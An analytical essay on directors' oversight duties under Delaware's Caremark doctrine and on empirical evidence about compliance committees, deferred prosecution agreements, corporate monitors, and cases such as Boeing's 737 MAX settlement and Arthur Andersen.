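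Deaths are not what makes a risk mission critical. Arlen finds that courts have generally asked whether the violation could cause severe long-term harm to the company, and she identifies three ways in which it might:

- Many customers might leave once they learned of the harm.
- A government agency might ground the company's planes, recall its products or exclude it from an important market.
- The company might lose something essential to its production, such as an oil pipeline.

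Arlen traces the requirement of a legal violation to causation. Shareholders must show that the board's neglect caused the company's loss, which means showing that a properly informed board would have discovered the problem and stopped it. If the problem was a crime, the second point is easy to prove, because directors who discover a crime must stop it. If it was a business risk, the directors could have known all about it and lawfully carried on because they expected a profit.

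*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) gives a different account of the same boundary. Allen's original duty covered business performance as well as legal compliance. That changed with a 2009 case in which Citigroup shareholders claimed that the directors had ignored the danger of subprime mortgages. The judge held that oversight duties were not meant to make directors liable for misjudging business risk. Bubb and Cohen think he could have dismissed the case simply because the complaint contained too little evidence of bad faith. But later judges followed his distinction, and no suit claiming that a board lacked a system for monitoring a business risk has survived a motion to dismiss.

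The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how much *Caremark* liability leaves out. The bank went eight months without a chief risk officer while rising interest rates threatened the value of its bonds. A Federal Reserve review found no evidence that managers had told the full board about repeated breaches of a key risk limit. Yet buying those bonds was legal, so Bubb and Cohen think a *Caremark* suit would probably fail.

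In the simpler case of the engineer who falsified a safety record, directors who set up no way of hearing about safety could face a suit like Marchand's if the law required the test and the product was the company's main one. They probably could not if only company policy required the test, even if the product injured just as many people. The duty does little where no law forbids the conduct, which could matter to the directors of AI companies.

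Arlen sees one way around this limit. Companies with risky products often mislead customers about the danger, and materially misleading statements are themselves illegal. A board that ignored weak cybersecurity might not be liable for the weakness, but it might be liable for failing to check what the company told customers about it. This liability would arise only if discovery of the misleading statements could threaten the company, either by driving away customers or by provoking a harsh response from regulators.

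### What protects directors

Bad faith is hard to prove when shareholders complain that directors did nothing, because a board that never discussed a risk leaves no record of having ignored it. For central legal risks, courts can infer bad faith from the absence of any reporting system. For other legal risks, shareholders usually need further evidence that the directors knew what they were neglecting. But once a warning reaches the board, the directors are not allowed to consciously ignore it, even if the risk is minor for the company.

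Bubb and Cohen point out that this can reward directors for not looking for misconduct. A board that sets up a hotline for bribery may receive a warning it has to act on, while shareholders of a technology company whose board has no hotline may never get enough evidence to sue. A plain corporate fine can discourage monitoring in the same way.

According to Arlen, when a suit survives a motion to dismiss, directors settle rather than go to trial, so shareholders can recover money without proving bad faith. Shareholders with credible grounds to suspect mismanagement can also demand company records, sometimes including directors' emails. These records can embarrass directors even if they are never found liable. Delaware narrowed these inspection rights in 2025.

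Since 1986, Delaware has let companies adopt charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. These provisions do not cover bad faith, and the company cannot pay directors' damages for it. Arlen writes that most directors' insurance does not cover bad faith either. But Bubb and Cohen stress that Delaware law allows companies to insure directors even against liabilities the company itself could not pay. A settlement contains no finding of bad faith, which may make it easier for an insurer to pay. If the insurer pays, the directors keep their savings, and the suit affects them mainly through their reputations and the price of the company's next policy.

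### A proposal to split the duty

Bubb and Cohen would replace the *Caremark* duty with two duties. One would protect shareholders by requiring directors to monitor the business. The other would protect the public by requiring directors to use the company's systems, including pay, to promote compliance with the law. A trucking company's directors would fail the second duty if the company paid bonuses that drivers could earn only by exceeding the legal limits on hours, even if it recorded those hours accurately.

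| | *Caremark* duty today | Proposed duty to monitor the business | Proposed duty to obey the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks does it cover? | In practice, breaches of law | Business risks, and legal risks that threaten the company | Anything the law forbids, however minor for the business |
| What must shareholders prove? | Bad faith | Gross negligence | Gross negligence for inattention, bad faith for deliberately allowing violations |
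| Can the charter free directors from damages? | No | Yes | No |
| Do profits from the crime reduce damages? | Disputed | Yes | No |

The last row matters most when a crime earns the company more than it costs. If a crime earned the company $50 million and cost it $40 million in fines and legal fees, subtracting the profit from those costs would leave nothing to recover from the directors. Under the proposed duty to obey the law, they could owe the full $40 million.

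The case for this second duty conflicts with Posner's rule that fines should match the harm on average. Under that rule, the expected penalty works like a price, and a company that would gain more than the penalty may as well commit the crime. Bubb and Cohen reply that actual penalties are not estimates of harm. A government that knows how much harm a ton of pollution does can tax each ton accordingly. When it cannot measure the harm but can tell which conduct is wrong, it forbids the conduct and sets a penalty to discourage it. On their view, a board that weighs the profits of bribery against the likely fine wrongly treats the fine as an estimate of the harm.

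Arlen would also extend directors' duties to protect the public, but she would keep the bad-faith standard. She argues that courts cannot judge whether a compliance system is good enough, and that directors who fear liability for negligence would resist detecting and reporting crimes. She prefers a short list of specific duties, such as receiving reports of serious suspected violations. Bubb and Cohen answer that courts already apply a gross negligence standard to how boards make other decisions. I find Arlen more persuasive, because a court can check whether the board received a report much more easily than it can tell a sound program from one that exists only on paper.

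Companies might also leave Delaware to avoid a stricter duty. Texas lets companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of the shares, and in 2026 the real estate company eXp World Holdings cited a pending derivative suit as one reason it was considering a move there. Bubb and Cohen think Delaware can be somewhat strict despite this risk, since Congress might take over corporate law if states seemed to let boards profit from crime.

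Even if Delaware adopted both duties, directors could let the company profit from harming outsiders in ways that no law forbids. The duty to obey the law would not apply, and the duty to monitor the business would protect only the shareholders, who would have gained from the harm.

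## Whether the threat of prosecution makes boards build oversight

Federal sentencing guidelines have rewarded companies for compliance programs since 1991, and Delaware's courts have expected directors to oversee legal compliance since 1996. If the economic argument for punishing companies is right, many boards should have responded without being charged. Most of the evidence concerns whether companies adopted compliance programs, but a company can adopt a poor program, and even a good one might not reduce wrongdoing.

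### How likely prosecution is

A typical US public company is unlikely to face federal prosecution. Armour, Garrett and colleagues' *Board Compliance* (2020) matched data on the boards of 6,372 US public companies between 2004 and 2017 with a registry of federal corporate prosecutions. In its breakdown by industry, 155 companies, or about 2.5%, were convicted, pleaded guilty or entered a deferred prosecution agreement during those 14 years. An earlier draft (2018) puts the share in any one year at about 0.3%.

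This risk may matter little to a board. By Garrett's average, a company worth $10 billion would pay about $9 million in penalties, and a 0.3% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $27,000 a year. A company whose employees are breaking the law runs a much higher risk, and the largest cases cost billions. But directors who believe their company is honest could reasonably conclude that more oversight is not worth their time.

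More recent numbers are also small. Federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal 2025, and only about eight of them were publicly traded. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, reports that since the early 2000s US agencies have pursued fewer cases against companies but obtained higher fines. Higher fines can make up for fewer cases only if directors take both into account. In Britain, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 senior manager test by July 2026.

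### How many boards have a compliance committee

Companies disclose almost nothing about what they spend on compliance, but they must disclose their board committees. Armour and colleagues, three of whom also wrote *Short-Changing Compliance*, therefore counted the companies with a board committee that had "compliance" in its name. Some dealt only with compliance, some combined it with risk, and some were audit committees renamed "Audit and Compliance".

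By 2017, only 4.85% of US public companies had such a committee. The number of companies with a stand-alone compliance committee had risen from 136 in 2004 to 157. Even among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share with any kind of compliance committee grew only from 5.3% to 6.8%.

Accounting firms had reported much higher figures. A 2016 PwC survey found separate compliance or ethics committees at 20% of companies, but most of the executives who responded worked in compliance, so their employers probably took compliance more seriously than other companies did. EY reported 16% for the S&P 500 in 2018, counting every committee with some compliance function.

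The 2018 draft sets out several hypotheses about which boards would create a committee:

- **Insurance.** Companies at high risk of prosecution create committees because an effective compliance program can earn leniency.
- **Signaling.** Investors may take a new committee as a sign that the company expects trouble, so boards avoid creating one unless investors already know about the risk.
- **Regulation.** Where regulators require every company in an industry to have a compliance program, a committee sends no bad signal, so more boards create one.
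- **Revelation.** After an enforcement action, investors know the worst, and a committee can show them that the company is improving.
- **Governance.** Boards with more independent directors can staff another committee more easily.

If insurance were the main motive, industries with more prosecutions should have more committees. The published figures show no such pattern:

| Industry | Companies that faced federal enforcement, 2004–17 | Companies with a compliance committee |
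|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12.5% | 0% |
| Food products | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Petroleum and natural gas | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Banking | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Health care | 1.7% | 28.4% |

In the draft, no more than 30% of companies had a compliance committee, even in finance and pharmaceuticals. In the published version, only health care comes close to 30%. The aircraft industry had the highest prosecution rate, but that was only three of 24 companies, and none of the 24 had a compliance committee.

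### Before and after enforcement

Armour and colleagues then used regressions to compare companies while allowing for differences in size, profitability and board make-up. A company that had faced enforcement in the previous three years had about 2.3 times the odds of having a committee. (This treats the article's coefficients as changes in log-odds, the only reading that makes sense, because they are too large to be marginal effects, as the article labels them.) A company with a 4% chance of having a committee without recent enforcement would have about a 9% chance with it. A simpler method in the draft gave larger increases, of about 12 percentage points one year after enforcement and 14 points two years after.

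Prosecutors demanded one of these committees in only five of 329 settlements and plea agreements with public companies. Armour and colleagues think boards created the committees to oversee the larger compliance programs that prosecutors did demand. That is plausible, but the regressions measure whether a company has a committee in a given year, without comparing each company with its own past. Some of the prosecuted companies may therefore have had a committee all along.

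In the mid-2000s, while authorities were investigating its financial statements, the insurer AIG created a board committee for regulation and compliance under a retired deputy police commissioner. The committee helped executives negotiate with New York's attorney general. The case shows that a board can act once its company is under investigation, but it is weak evidence of how boards behave when they have no reason to expect prosecution.

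A better test of the threat alone uses the prosecution rate in a company's industry over the previous three years. Armour and colleagues found no significant link between this rate and whether a company had a committee. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out a large response to ordinary changes in risk. If an industry's prosecution rate tripled from the average of 0.2% to 0.6%, the odds of having a committee would rise by less than 4% on the best estimate, and by about 10% at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

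This test uses a separate baseline for each industry, so it measures how boards react when prosecutions in their industry become more or less common. It could miss a response to risks that have been high for decades. The baselines offer only limited evidence of such a response. Among the heavily regulated industries the study singles out, health care had significantly more committees, but pharmaceuticals and petroleum did not.

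Directors' own experience seems to matter more than prosecutions of other companies. A company's odds of having a compliance committee were about 1.6 times as high if one of its directors also sat on the board of another company that had one. Companies that share directors may be alike in other ways, so this does not prove that directors carry the idea from one board to another. Larger companies and those with larger boards were also more likely to have a committee.

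The researchers also spoke to compliance officers and independent directors, who said a new committee takes up a lot of directors' scarce time. Independent directors work part-time, and another committee means more meetings and documents to read. The interviewees said companies would typically create one only after a strong shock, such as a scandal or an enforcement action. Many boards may therefore lack a committee because their directors are busy, even if they worry about prosecution. In either case, the general threat of prosecution has not been strong enough to make these boards create one.

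### Why a committee is a rough measure of oversight

A board can oversee compliance vigorously without a permanent committee. In 2016 the board of LendingClub, an online lender, learned of a problem with $22 million in loan sales. It quickly got the founder and chief executive to resign, and had a group of independent directors investigate with outside lawyers. The company reported the misconduct, and the authorities did not prosecute the company. LendingClub never created a permanent compliance committee, so by the study's measure, its board would look the same as one that had done nothing.

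Most boards assign compliance oversight to the audit committee, which every public company must have. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of its listed companies to oversee legal compliance. Boards seem to prefer this arrangement when they have a choice. After Enron collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission let companies designate either the audit committee or a separate committee to receive lawyers' reports of serious misconduct. Twenty companies created a separate committee in 2004, and only three still had one in 2017.

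Counting committees by name also misclassifies some of them. The count includes an audit committee that adds "compliance" to its title without changing its work, but omits a food safety committee whose title lacks the word, even though that committee might deal with the company's most serious legal risk.

The charters of compliance committees suggest that they usually do more than audit committees to oversee compliance. Many have specific tasks, such as reviewing the code of conduct or the compliance program, whereas audit committees concentrate on financial matters. But their powers vary. The health insurer Cigna's committee can start its own investigations, while Southwest Airlines' committee is not responsible for investigations under its charter.

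The slow spread of committees is therefore reasonable evidence that boards did not reorganize in response to the threat of prosecution. It is weaker evidence about how many companies adopted compliance programs, since a program can exist without a board committee. Surveys suggest that compliance departments have grown, but the growth could come from regulations that require them as well as from fear of prosecution.

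### How good the programs are

Companies' opinions of their own compliance programs are of little use. In PwC's 2018 survey, 85% of companies rated their compliance well above the average for their peers.

Judges applying the sentencing guidelines have almost never found a compliance program good enough for the discount. According to a note in the 2018 draft, which cites the U.S. Sentencing Commission, only five companies received credit for an effective program between 1992 and 2012, and none did between fiscal 2009 and 2012.

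More than five companies may have had good programs, because the Commission's figures leave out companies that prosecutors declined to charge or offered a deferred prosecution agreement, and a good program can lead to either outcome. Many of the organizations that courts do sentence are also very small, and a business with 20 employees is unlikely to have a compliance department. Still, a board that considered building a program to earn the sentencing discount would have found almost no examples of companies that had received it. It could more realistically have hoped for leniency from prosecutors, although that was less predictable than the discount.

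### Whether committees go with fewer prosecutions

The 2018 draft also tested whether companies with committees later faced fewer enforcement actions. The results appear to depend on the committee's age. Having a committee one year earlier was associated with a chance of enforcement 2.8 percentage points higher, while having one two years earlier was associated with a chance 2.6 points lower. Armour and colleagues suggested that boards rush to create committees when they discover a problem, hoping for leniency, and that older committees make compliance programs more effective.

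The first suggestion fits AIG's history, but the results do not support the second. Only about 0.3% of companies face enforcement in a given year, so a committee cannot reduce the chance by 2.6 points. The draft labels its variable "creation", but the numbers make sense only if the variable records whether the company had a committee in each of the two earlier years. The two effects then have to be added together for a company with an older committee:

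| Committee | Estimated difference in the yearly chance of enforcement, compared with no committee |
|---|---|
| Existed one year ago but not two years ago | 2.8 points higher |
| Existed in both years | 0.2 points higher |

On this reading, companies with established committees faced enforcement about as often as companies with none. The published article omits the test and cautions that its data do not show causation.

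Even a clear fall in prosecutions would be hard to interpret. A committee that uncovers crimes may lead to more prosecutions at first, just as monitoring can raise a company's expected fines. But if the company reports the crimes and prosecutors decline to charge it, prosecutions may fall while the number of crimes stays the same.

### Whether the threat reduces wrongdoing

Chester Bowles, who ran the federal Office of Price Administration in the 1940s, thought that 20% of businesses would obey any regulation and 5% would try to evade it. The remaining 75% would obey as long as they expected the government to catch and punish the 5%. Officials and scholars still quote this rule of thumb, but *Building Better Compliance* points out that Bowles had no systematic research behind it. If he was right, punishing a few companies would lead most of the others to obey.

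Prosecution counts cannot settle the question, because a year without cases could mean that every company obeyed the law or that the authorities caught none of those that broke it. Lund and Sarin looked for other evidence of corporate crime in suspicious-transaction reports filed with the US Treasury, consumer complaints to a federal agency and whistleblower reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They tentatively concluded that the United States does not deter corporate crime enough. *Building Better Compliance*, a response to their article, takes the data to suggest that larger fines alone would not be sufficient. These records track wrongdoing more closely than prosecution counts do, but they can also grow when complaining becomes easier or more rewarding.

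The broadest summary of the research is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 effect estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence. It sorts the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy, and combinations of measures. Among the measures that authorities used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and even that result varied with the type of study and how researchers measured the effect.

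This evidence weakens the case for relying on punishment alone, though the lack of a significant effect does not prove that punishment has none. Schell-Busey and colleagues point to strategies for deterring gang violence and to responsive regulation, in which officials begin with persuasion and use harsher measures if a company does not cooperate. They also urge researchers to define corporate crime more consistently and to evaluate specific programs. Braithwaite, the scholar most closely associated with responsive regulation, commented on the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016). He thought that it had found a surprising number of useful studies but that most of the tests had limits.

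*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review, covered research on new laws, inspections, punishments and non-punitive measures. Its search ended in the summer of 2012, so it cannot include evidence on more recent laws. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which maps research of this kind, has high confidence in this review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' 2016 one. According to Goudie's summary of the 2014 review for the Campbell Collaboration, regulatory measures had a small but consistent deterrent effect on offending by individuals. This does not show that the threat of a corporate conviction makes boards prevent crime.

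Research on pollution also suggests that regulation can work. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied businesses' environmental performance in several countries and found that some contaminated discharges had fallen by 80% to 90%. According to *Building Better Compliance*, these declines were a response to regulations rather than to pressure from communities and activists. A regulator that limits discharges and checks them regularly is a much more immediate threat to a company than a prosecutor who may never hear of a crime.

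### What a better test would need

Corporate wrongdoing can fall for reasons unrelated to the law. American air has become much cleaner over the past 50 years, partly because factories moved abroad. To separate the effect of a new law from such changes, researchers need to compare companies covered by the law with similar companies that it doesn't cover.

Stefan Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value*, which Armour and colleagues cite, examines how Britain's foreign bribery law affected companies with subsidiaries in countries prone to corruption. If such a law lowers a company's value, investors evidently expect the company to lose money through penalties or through business it can no longer win with bribes. But a fall in value does not show whether the board improved its controls, and a company can also reduce its risk by leaving those countries.

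Britain's newer offense of failing to prevent fraud makes a more direct test possible because it applies only to large organizations. Companies with slightly too few employees and too little turnover to be covered should otherwise resemble those that are just large enough. Researchers could compare how the two groups changed their fraud controls after the offense took effect in September 2025. If controls improved only at the larger companies, the offense would be the likely reason, provided that no other legal duty began at the same size and that companies had not kept themselves small to avoid the law.

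To learn whether the controls worked, researchers would also need a measure of fraud that does not depend on companies discovering it themselves. Otherwise the companies with the best controls might appear to have the most fraud.

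## What changes in a company after it is prosecuted

The general threat of prosecution has led few boards to reorganize, but once prosecutors have caught a company, they can make better internal checks a condition of settling the case. Arlen and Kahan (2016), in *Prosecutors in the Boardroom*, describe how federal prosecutors moved from only fining large companies to regularly ordering changes in their governance.

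Prosecutors mostly do this through deferred prosecution agreements. Haugh and McCartney (2024) put the average between 2012 and 2021 at 38 agreements a year, compared with 136 corporate convictions. But most convicted organizations are small. Among publicly listed companies, agreements make up more than half of the outcomes, according to Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*

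### What companies have to promise

Kaal and Lacine, in *The Effect of Deferred and Non-Prosecution Agreements on Corporate Governance*, examined all 271 publicly available agreements from 1993 to 2013. About 97% required some change in governance. The agreements included board changes in 38% of cases, new oversight duties for senior managers in 30%, and monitoring requirements in 46%. They also changed the company's business in 30% of cases, sometimes by closing whole units.

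Gallo and colleagues extended these data to 2019 but kept only the 193 agreements with listed companies. Of these, 82% required a new or improved compliance program, 51% required board changes, and 31% required an outside monitor. The average agreement lasted 30 months. The median payment was $17 million, and a few very large cases raised the average to $95 million.

Only about 3% of the agreements that Kaal and Lacine studied changed the board by adding independent directors. More often, the same directors stayed and took on extra reporting obligations.

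Some companies had to accept monitors with broad powers. In 2005 the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb settled a securities fraud case by agreeing to a monitor who could require any steps he thought necessary for the company to comply with the agreement. He reported to the Department of Justice every quarter, and senior managers could read his reports only after the department had. He later uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

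In 80% of the agreements Gallo and colleagues studied, the company had taken remedial measures before settling. If a company's conduct later improves, the agreement may be only part of the reason.

### Agreements compared with guilty pleas

Critics say agreements let large companies escape conviction. Defenders answer that the required reforms prevent more crime than a conviction would. Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct*, tested these claims on US public companies, which signed 127 agreements and entered 85 guilty pleas between 2001 and 2018. Her tests use the settlements from 2003 to 2016 and follow the companies until 2018.

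Shirley estimated how each company's yearly chance of several kinds of misconduct changed after its first settlement, allowing for trends that affected all the companies. The table gives her results in percentage points. A dagger marks changes that are statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

| Outcome | After an agreement, all crimes | After a guilty plea, all crimes | After an agreement, financial crimes | After a guilty plea, financial crimes |
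|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that federal prosecutors pursued | −14† | +2 | −18† | −21 |
| Accounting misconduct that the securities regulator punished | −8† | 0 | −10† | +8 |
| Regulatory violation | +7† | 0 | +9† | +15† |
| Material weakness in internal controls | +1 | +5 | +7 | +17† |

The first row is the main evidence that agreements reduce repeat crime. Across all crimes, the difference between agreements and guilty pleas is statistically significant. Among financial crimes, such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, the chance of a crime fell by about as much after a plea as after an agreement, although so few companies pleaded guilty that the estimate for pleas is very imprecise.

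Shirley's definition of repeat crime may explain part of the difference. She counts any year in which a company committed a crime that led to a prosecution, including the crime behind its first settlement. Companies therefore tend to look worse before they settle than afterwards, especially if the original crime lasted for years. A long bribery scheme would produce a larger drop than a single oil spill. Prosecutors settled 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases with agreements, but 30 of 34 environmental cases with guilty pleas.

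Shirley's data also do not establish that agreements lead to more regulatory violations than convictions do. Violations increased after agreements, but the gap between agreements and guilty pleas is small enough to be due to chance, and among financial crimes violations rose more after guilty pleas.

The differences in internal controls and accounting misconduct after financial crimes are both statistically significant, but they are based on very few convictions, since only 18 of the 85 guilty pleas were for financial crimes. A company may also report more control weaknesses because it or its auditors are looking harder.

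Shirley found no significant additional effect on repeat crime when agreements required a compliance program, a compliance officer or a monitor. If required reforms explained the lower rate of repeat crime, companies with these stricter terms should have reoffended less than other companies with agreements. But only 19 agreements required a compliance officer and 36 required a monitor, so she could have missed a moderate effect.

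Prosecutors choose which companies get which settlement, so none of these comparisons is an experiment. Companies with agreements had average assets of about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also consider whether a company reported its crime, cooperated and began to reform. A company that did all this might have behaved better afterwards under any settlement. Shirley therefore describes her results only as associations.

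### What happens while a monitor is there

Gallo and colleagues compared companies that had all signed agreements, 59 with a monitor and 134 without. This avoids comparing agreements with convictions, but prosecutors also choose which companies get a monitor. Companies that had disclosed their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get one. Companies with larger penalties or a lower share of independent directors were more likely to get one. Size and profitability made no significant difference.

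Gallo and colleagues measured later misconduct with Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. While a monitor was on site, a company had 18% to 25% fewer violations than it would have had if it had followed the trend at companies without monitors. The difference disappeared after the monitor left.

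Gallo and colleagues equate this with eight to 12 fewer violations per company, but they apply the percentages to all 46 violations that the average company had over 20 years. At that rate, a company would have about six violations during a 30-month agreement, so a monitor would prevent only one or so.

Gallo and colleagues found no decline in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency when a monitor was present, which is evidence against theeased scrutiny by regulators that could otherwise explain the drop. The drop also held when they matched companies with and without monitors on size, penalties, governance and the wording of their agreements. Unmeasured differences between the companies would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the effect away.

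Some doubts remain because Violation Tracker does not give the year of the misconduct, and Shirley estimates that punishment follows two to four years after misconduct ends. Some penalties during a monitor's term may therefore be for earlier conduct. Also, nearly half the monitors were appointed in foreign bribery cases, while 62% of the violations concerned employment or the environment. It is not obvious why someone checking for bribes would reduce violations of workplace law, though a monitor might improve compliance throughout a company.

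To find out how monitors might have this effect, Gallo and colleagues measured how much companies talked about ethics and compliance on earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. They used the question-and-answer part of the transcripts because executives are less likely to be reading from a script. Starting with "ethics", "compliance" and related forms, they used a language model to find other words that people used in similar contexts. A company's score for each year was the weighted share of these words in its transcripts.

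Scores at companies with monitors rose by 24% to 28% relative to other companies, then fell back when the monitors left. Gallo and colleagues interpret this as a temporary change in norms, the behavior that a group rewards and teaches to new members. They estimate that this change accounts for the entire drop in violations. But executives may mention compliance more often just because investors want to know about the monitor. The score is a more direct measure of what executives were thinking about than of how a salesperson or plant manager behaved.

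The changes in norms lasted longer when the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer. Choosing monitors with different backgrounds might also help. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, Root Martinez (2026) points out that most monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the original failure was in engineering, finance or culture. She suggests teams that combine legal knowledge with expertise in the company's industry and in how organizations behave.

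Monitors are also expensive. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor's direct costs are about 2% of a company's net income. They also found a lasting decline in patenting at companies with monitors, perhaps because managers became more cautious. A board that dislikes these effects may abandon the monitor's methods as soon as it can.

The return of violations is the important result for the economic argument, because monitors are supposed to leave behind internal checks that the company then keeps up. On this evidence, an outsider who reports to prosecutors can reduce violations, but directors and managers do not usually maintain the improvement after the outsider leaves.

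### What happens to the chief executive

Preet Bharara, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, complained that after a company settles, "the CEO even gets a raise". In *Do Heads Roll?*, Garrett, Li and Rajgopal (2018) tested this complaint by comparing 109 public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2000 and 2014 with other large companies.

In one study, 25 chief executives lost or left their jobs in the year of the settlement, a significantly higher rate than at other companies. Forced departures explained the difference. There was no evidence of a general pay cut. Chief executives who stayed received unusually large bonuses in the settlement year, possibly as a reward for getting the company through the case. Those who left had received lower salaries and bonuses the year before.

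These figures do not show that boards ignored the crimes. In about 60% of the agreements that Gallo and colleagues studied, the company had changed its chief executive between the period of the crime and the year before the agreement. Crimes can take years to come to light, so many of those changes were probably routine. Even so, a successor who arrived after the crime may not deserve a pay cut, and a study that counts only departures in the settlement year misses anyone the board removed earlier.

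Prosecutors rarely intervene in the leadership or pay of senior executives. Garrett and colleagues report that few agreements required a new chief executive, and none dealt with senior officers' pay. Terms about pay usually concern lower-level employees whose bonuses may have encouraged the crime. Prosecutors charged only 26 chief executives in connection with the 306 agreements of 2001 to 2014. A chief executive who oversees poor internal checks therefore has some reason to fear losing the job, but much less to fear prosecution.

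### Whether conviction destroys a company

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, is the standard example of the harm a conviction can do to innocent people. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, Andersen turned down a plea bargain and a deferred prosecution agreement, insisting that prosecutors clear it completely. In June 2002 a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice for destroying Enron documents.

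Andersen's fine was only $500,000, but the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies, which effectively closed it. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* reports that about 28,000 people lost their jobs in the United States alone. The Supreme Court later reversed the conviction, too late to save the firm.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Markoff (2012) looked for other cases like Andersen's among 51 publicly traded companies he identified as convicted between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives his counts: 36 were still in business on the same stock exchange without a merger or name change, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favorable terms, and four had failed. Markoff attributed none of the four failures to a conviction.

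This is good evidence that most listed companies can survive a conviction, but the 51 in Markoff's sample may have been more likely to survive than average. If prosecutors gave agreements to the companies they thought a conviction would destroy, those companies never entered the sample. Andersen was also outside it, because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. Its business depended on investors trusting its audits, and a conviction for destroying documents undermined that trust. Markoff accepts that some companies are vulnerable in this way, and he would reserve agreements for cases in which a conviction threatens the company's core business. He notes that many plea agreements require compliance programs too.

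Deferred prosecution agreements may not protect employees as well as prosecutors hope. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019) compares 109 companies that signed these agreements to 496 that the government prosecuted. Three years later, growth in both sales and employment was about 11 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements, and their stock returns were 21 points lower.

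These results are preliminary, and the comparison group probably includes many cases that were not criminal convictions, since Shirley found only 85 guilty pleas by US public companies. Prosecutors may also have offered agreements to companies that were already in more trouble. The figures cast doubt on the idea that an agreement protects employees, but they do not show that a conviction would have been better for them.

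### Boeing from 2021 to 2025

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Two of the company's pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the terms of a settlement that required reform but no monitor.

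Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The rest was compensation, with $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Boeing also promised to strengthen its compliance program and report on its progress. Prosecutors saw no need for a monitor, partly because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

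On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. In May, the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing denied this. The blowout was a manufacturing failure and does not by itself show that Boeing had neglected its promises about fraud. But if the department was right, Boeing had spent three years under threat of prosecution without setting up the checks it had promised.

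In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor's work.

After a change of administration, the department offered a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. Boeing still had to pay the second fine and spend the $455 million, and it agreed to provide another $444.5 million for the families. It would hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the criminal case in November 2025. He thought the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough, but concluded that the law did not allow him to refuse to dismiss the case on that ground.

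According to the Justice Department, Boeing's 2021 settlement did not produce the internal checks it required. Boeing paid more money for breaking it but was not convicted. Other companies may conclude that prosecutors will negotiate again if they break an agreement, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to make them reform. One case cannot show whether a monitor would have changed the outcome, but a monitor would have given prosecutors an independent account of Boeing's compliance program before the agreement's three-year term was nearly over.

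O'Connor's limited power is typical. Judges can reject a deferred prosecution agreement but seldom do, and they have no role in a non-prosecution agreement that prosecutors sign before filing charges. The law professor Kaleb Byars argues for mandatory judicial review of deferred prosecution agreements. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, he reports that about two-thirds of the 39 agreements from 2021 to 2024 carried penalties below the sentencing guidelines range.

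### When prosecutors appoint monitors now

Policy on monitors has changed with each recent administration. Under President Obama, about a third of agreements required one. In 2018, during the first Trump administration, the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors that many cases would not need a monitor. The Biden administration reversed that guidance in 2021 and 2022, telling prosecutors to judge the need for a monitor on the merits of each case.

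The Criminal Division tightened its policy again in May 2025. Prosecutors must now consider four things:

- how likely the company is to commit further crimes that significantly affect US interests
- whether a regulator or other government body already oversees it effectively
- how good its compliance program and culture are at the time of the settlement
- whether it can test and update its own controls

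If prosecutors do impose a monitor, they must cap the monitor's hourly rates and approve a budget.

The department-wide policy of March 2026 moves further away from monitors, since companies in its middle tier do not get one. The Fraud Section had already imposed no monitors in its 2025 settlements. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 corporate settlements and public decisions not to prosecute that year, not far from earlier totals, so a lack of cases does not explain the absence of monitors.

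Gallo and colleagues' results give this policy some support, because monitors are costly and their effect fades. But the results also suggest that companies without a monitor commit more violations during the agreement. Without a monitor, prosecutors also have to rely more on the company's own account of its program.

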